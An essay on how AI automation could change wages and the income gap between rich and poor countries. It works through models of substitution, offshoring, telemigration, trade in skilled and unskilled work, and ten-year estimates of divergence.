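Two weeks later, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) cited that post and a companion piece on wages as showing how little economic theory alone can settle. In their review of the field, he and Korinek similarly conclude that wages may rise or fall after full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. That direction matters because machines that work without people could become so profitable that investors stop building tools for people, which would lower wages even if land were plentiful.

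Barnett and Trammell therefore disagree less about the theory than about how to apply it. Barnett considers the conditions for falling wages likely enough to assign them probabilities. I find the case for his long-run forecast stronger than the case for his 20-year one. The 20-year forecast depends on whether AI speeds up construction and research as much as it adds to the supply of workers, and we can't determine this from the production function.

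### How close AI comes to a perfect substitute

All these ceilings assume that enough compute can replace a person. Restrepo applies this assumption even to therapy, arguing that a system that knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour could make up for its lack of a human touch, though α would be very high. That is plausible for patients who want to get better, but if customers want a person, no amount of compute can substitute for one and the ceiling no longer applies. Barnett allows for such preferences, as well as for laws that protect human workers and a reluctance to let AI manage things. Zhu adds legal liability and physical presence.

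Restrepo covers physical work by counting energy along with compute, but a robot nurse also needs a body. If robots are scarce, the ceiling on a nurse's pay is the cost of renting a robot, and chip prices are a poor guide to that cost.

When agents are partial substitutes for human workers, the effect on wages depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Zhu's more general model, the ratio of the human wage to the cost of an agent rises in proportion to the ratio of agent to human labor, raised to the power 1/σ. Suppose the cost of an agent falls to a tenth and firms use 100 times as much agent labor. The human wage does not change if σ is 2, but falls by 84% if σ is 10.

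The elasticity differs between tasks, so the pay of people with similar credentials can diverge. Zhu contrasts a junior paralegal, who might spend 80% of her time on work that agents can do, with a senior litigator who spends 30%. The paralegal's pay is exposed to the price of compute, while the litigator may earn more because cheap document review makes courtroom strategy more valuable.

Some of this substitution has begun. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI and Ipsos published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. Replacing a whole employee is harder. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the institute tried six models on its own real work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees.

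## Whether AI and services trade would bring wages in rich and poor countries together

AI can narrow the gap between a bookkeeper's pay in Chicago and in Manila in two ways. If it translates and coaches, Chicago firms can hire in Manila more easily, and the gap shrinks toward the remaining extra cost of hiring abroad. If AI keeps the books itself, neither bookkeeper can charge more than the AI costs. Pay becomes more equal in both cases, but the bookkeeper in Manila gains only in the first.

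Suppose bookkeeping pays $30 an hour in Chicago and $6 in Manila, and distance costs a firm another $24 an hour in supervision, delays and mistakes. A bookkeeper in Manila then costs the firm $30 an hour in total, so it has no reason to switch. If AI cuts the extra cost to $10, firms hire in Manila until the two wages are $10 apart, for example at $20 and $10. If AI later learns to do the work itself for $3 an hour, neither bookkeeper can charge more than $3. Offshoring also ends, because a bookkeeper in Manila would cost the firm $10 an hour even at a wage of zero.

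The work would leave Manila well before AI became as cheap as a worker there. With AI at $15 an hour, a firm would pay her at most $5. She can earn $6 from local clients, so she would turn the firm down even though AI still costs two and a half times her local wage.

Cheaper hiring could also lead to wages other than $20 and $10. If Manila has many more capable people than foreign firms need, pay there stays near $6 and pay in Chicago falls to $16, so the gap narrows only because Chicago workers earn less.

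### Hiring across borders

In *Telemigration and development*, Baldwin and Dingel (2021) use the word telemigration for working from home in one country for an employer in another. Baldwin's 2019 book was about how disruptive this could be. The case for disruption is that the cost of moving ideas and data is falling much faster than the cost of moving goods, and that a lot of office work consists of ideas and data. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that workers abroad could do 22% to 29% of American jobs within a decade or two.

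But jobs that can be done remotely may not move abroad. Baldwin and Dingel point out that these jobs depend more than others on good English, persuasion and reading other people. Public relations specialists, for example, score 4.96 on a five-point scale of how much English matters. AI translation and coaching could help foreign workers with these skills, but an AI that can write persuasive English for a publicist in Hanoi can also write it for her client in Seattle. Foreign workers therefore benefit only while AI can help them but cannot replace them.

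To estimate how many jobs might move, Baldwin and Dingel used a gravity model, in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. They took "other business services" as the category closest to telemigration. In data on the G20 countries for 2005–2019, this trade is proportional to distance raised to the power −0.707. They then imagined cutting the distance between two countries by a quarter, which, for a client in Palo Alto, would put Bangalore near Taipei. By their reckoning exports would rise by about 18%. (That is a linear approximation. The formula itself gives 0.75^−0.707 = 1.23, or 23%.)

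The job estimates come from dividing each country's exports by what an IT worker earns there. India sold the United States about $11 billion of these services in 2019, equivalent to 2.38 million jobs. An 18% increase would add 420,000 jobs in a country with a labor force of about half a billion. China, Brazil and Canada would each gain fewer than 70,000.

The estimate is small because the trade starts from a low base and because, in a gravity model, a given percentage cut in costs always produces the same percentage rise in trade. Even doubling or tripling these exports would not change the development path of most poor countries. India's exports of such services grew 12% a year between 2005 and 2019, almost fivefold in all, but part of that increase came from India's growing capacity to supply them.

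Baldwin and Dingel doubt the constant percentage, and they built an alternative in which small changes can have large effects. In it, innovation in most services is slow, so know-how has had time to spread, and workers in poor countries are about equally far behind in most office tasks. Rich countries keep a big lead only in a few sophisticated services. A single barrier then holds back nearly all the other tasks. If 80 office tasks become worth offshoring when the extra cost of hiring abroad drops below $18 an hour, a fall from $24 to $19 moves none of them, and a further fall to $17 moves all 80, at least until wages adjust. Past growth in services trade would give little warning of such a jump. Whether productivity has this pattern is an open empirical question.

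Online job platforms already make distance matter much less, but pay on them still varies widely between countries. *The global polarisation of remote work* (2021) found that workers in the United States, Britain and Russia charged more than $30 an hour on average, while workers in Bangladesh and the Philippines earned about $6. These averages mix different kinds of work, but that isn't the main explanation. According to *The International Price of Remote Work*, a worker's country accounts for almost a third of the variance in pay on one large platform. Pay rises with the country's GDP per person, even after controlling for occupation, workers' observable characteristics and the employer's location.

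Workers' wage histories suggest that local labor market conditions partly determine what they earn online. That makes $16 and $6 a more likely outcome in the bookkeeping example than $20 and $10, since a few hundred thousand new jobs would barely raise local pay in a country of India's size. Still, remote work narrows the gap somewhat. Cavallo (2022) reports that remote wages are more equal across countries than local wages.

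### If AI replaces skilled workers

AI that does the work itself could also bring average wages together, depending on which workers it replaces. A 2026 model in Kim's newsletter *Global Developments* adds AI to the Heckscher–Ohlin framework. The North has many skilled workers (those with a lot of formal education), and the South has few. Trade equalizes pay for each type of worker across the two regions, so the North's average wage is higher only because more of its people are skilled. AI then becomes a perfect substitute for skilled workers but does no unskilled work.

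An example with invented numbers shows what follows. The North has 20 people, 12 of them skilled, and the South has 80 people, 8 of them skilled. World output is

Y = 2 × √(skilled work × unskilled work)

and each worker earns her marginal product. AI adds 60 units of skilled work to the 20 that people supply, and the North owns 80% of it, the share that the newsletter's model assumes.

| | Before AI | With AI |
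|---|---|---|
| Skilled wage | 2 | 1 |
| Unskilled wage | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average wage, North | 1.4 | 1 |
| Average wage, South | 0.65 | 1 |
| AI income per person, North | 0 | 2.4 |
| AI income per person, South | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total income per person, North | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Total income per person, South | 0.65 | 1.15 |

Skilled work becomes abundant and loses its wage premium, while unskilled work becomes relatively scarce and gains value. Average wages in the North and South converge completely. The South ends up better off than before, but the ratio of Northern to Southern incomes rises from 2.2 to 3.0 because most of the income from AI goes to the North, where a fifth of humanity lives.

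In this example, the South would have to own 40% of the AI to keep the income ratio from rising. With much more AI, everyone would do unskilled work, AI would earn half of world income, and the required share would rise to 50%. Under the newsletter's own parameters, the required share is around two-thirds, while the South's current share of AI capital is in the low single digits. Hosting foreign-owned data centers would do little to raise the South's share of the profits, since rent and electricity payments stay much the same however valuable AI becomes.

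The divergence depends on AI owners earning more than it costs them to supply AI. Competition among suppliers would pass that margin on to users. If supplying a unit of AI in the example costs 0.25 units of output and anyone can do it, suppliers expand until skilled work pays only 0.25. Everyone then does unskilled work at a wage of 4 in both regions, and AI owners earn no rents, so incomes converge along with wages. The newsletter mentions this possibility in a footnote and describes continuing rents as the fairer assumption, but whether rents continue affects the result more than the ownership shares do.

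The model also attributes the whole income gap to skills. According to the newsletter, skills explain about half of it, so a large gap would remain even if the skill premium disappeared. And if AI makes skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, their pay rises and the North's lead in wages grows too.

### If AI replaces unskilled workers

In a 2022 paper, Alonso, Berg and colleagues modeled robots that replace unskilled workers and found that countries diverge. The same invented economy shows why. If the 60 units of machine work are unskilled, the unskilled wage falls from 0.5 to 0.38 and the skilled wage rises from 2 to 2.65. The average wage rises by 24% in the North and falls by 7% in the South, not counting income from owning the robots.

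Language models have so far affected office work more than physical work, which favors wage convergence between rich and poor countries. Cheap robots would have the opposite effect.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, worry about poor countries even without a split between skilled and unskilled labor. In their model, a poor country has only labor, which it uses to make goods for export. Rich countries combine those goods with capital (including their workers' education) to produce

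Y = K^α · L^(1−α)

where L is the world's labor, and labor's share of income is 1 − α. Automation raises α. Firms adopt it if K/L is above 1, and it lowers the wage if K/L is below e^(1/(1−α)).

With α at 0.3, that upper limit is about 4.2. If the world has 3 units of capital per worker and α rises to 0.4, output grows by 12% and the wage falls by 4%. A country that depends on exporting labor-intensive goods becomes poorer in absolute terms while the world gets richer. With 10 units of capital per worker, the same change would raise the wage by 8%, because automation would relieve a serious labor shortage.

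As in the models of a single economy, more capital can reverse the loss over time, but not if natural resources are too scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when machines are perfect substitutes for people, all the long-run gains from productivity growth go to the owners of those resources. A poor country with copper or lithium could then do well, but through income from those resources rather than wages. However, AI may also reduce the need for natural resources, in which case the countries that export them would lose.

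A government can tax the winners from automation and compensate the losers if both live in the same country. Here they live in different countries, and no institution has the power to make such transfers across borders.

### Assistants and autonomous agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamas, 2023) models firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. In this model, AI that can only assist benefits the least knowledgeable people most, which is the hope behind AI coaching for telemigrants, while AI that can work alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

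Ide and Talamas (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, apply the idea to trade between an advanced and an emerging economy. Before AI, the advanced economy specializes in solving problems and the emerging one in routine knowledge work. Call centers in the Philippines and India are the standard example. When AI arrives, firms turn compute, most of it in the advanced economy, into autonomous agents.

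The effect of AI agents on trade depends on how much the agents know, according to *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, a summary in IESE Insight, which is published by the authors' business school. If the agents know about as much as an ordinary worker, firms in the emerging economy can use them for routine work, and the country's most capable people move up to problem solving, which it might even begin to export. If the agents are experts, they add to the advanced economy's supply of problem solvers, which raises demand for the emerging economy's routine work.

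So more capable AI could increase offshoring, the opposite of what happened to the bookkeeper in Manila. The difference is likely because compute is scarce, and a firm that can use an agent as an expert won't use it for routine work that people do cheaply. Once there is enough compute for both kinds of work, the $3 cap applies again.

Emerging economies cannot do much about this on their own. Ide and Talamas find that banning autonomous AI only in the emerging economy does little for its lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable ones. A Philippine ban would not bring back the Chicago firm's business, because the firm could still have AI do its books for $3.

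### Estimates for the next decade

In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimate how much AI will add to incomes in the OECD and G20 countries over ten years. For each industry, they multiply the productivity gain on a task that uses AI (which they put at 30%) by the share of tasks that AI affects and by the expected rise in adoption. For example, if AI affects half of an industry's tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 6%. They then feed these gains into a model of world trade.

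In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person. The United States and countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as Switzerland and Britain, are near the top. Over a decade, the difference between the highest and lowest figures would widen an income gap by about 9%. This divergence is slow, and much smaller than the fivefold gap in pay on the job platforms.

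Trade spreads some of the gains from AI across countries, and cheaper imports account for up to half of the benefit in the Latin American and Central and Eastern European members of the OECD. A country that adopts no AI still gets the cheaper imports, but its exporters have to match the lower prices of foreign competitors, so it may gain little overall. Its terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports relative to its imports, could move either way. Learning from trading partners could help more, tripling the productivity gains in some Latin American countries under strong assumptions.

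These estimates leave out the main forces in the bookkeeping example. Filippucci and colleagues do not model AI making trade cheaper, although they cite a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu in which machine translation increased trade in one setting. They also do not model firms bringing offshored work home to give it to AI. Their baseline measure of which tasks AI affects reflects what language models could do in 2023, so it probably understates how many tasks the models of 2026 affect.

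The IMF, in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (2026), likewise expects a temporary but possibly long divergence. Advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster immediately, while poorer ones adopt it later, and until then a higher cost of capital slows their growth.

### The export route out of poverty

AI may threaten poor countries' future jobs more than their current ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) recounts how South Korea's GDP per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. Korea started with simple manufactured exports, competed on low wages, and used what its workers and firms learned to move into steel, ships and electronics. If machines do the simple work more cheaply, a country can't start this way. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has already developed enough to be among the winners from AI, while other countries may stop catching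 up or fall back.

Services seemed to offer an alternative to manufacturing. Kenya has been aiming for a million outsourcing jobs within five years, and a December 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers puts the pay for remote digital work at two to four times that of manufacturing. But language models are best at this kind of work. The commentary forecasts that India will lose perhaps half a million jobs in data entry, claims processing and similar work over three years. That would be more than the 420,000 jobs that Baldwin and Dingel thought India might gain from a large fall in the cost of distance.

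This is a forecast, and the evidence on employment in Indian call centers is scattered. Even if the forecast is right, half a million jobs are about 0.1% of India's labor force, so the direct effect on Indian wages would be slight. The loss would matter more for Kenya and other countries that were counting on the same industry to grow.

Under full automation, wages could be the same in Lagos and London without Lagos getting any closer to London's income. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that poor countries catch up mainly by importing capital and know-how that quickly make their underused labor more productive. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears. Capital might still flow to a poor country with cheap land or sunshine, but most of the income would go to whoever owned the capital.

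People in poor countries would then depend on owning capital or on transfers from abroad. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that large, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent.
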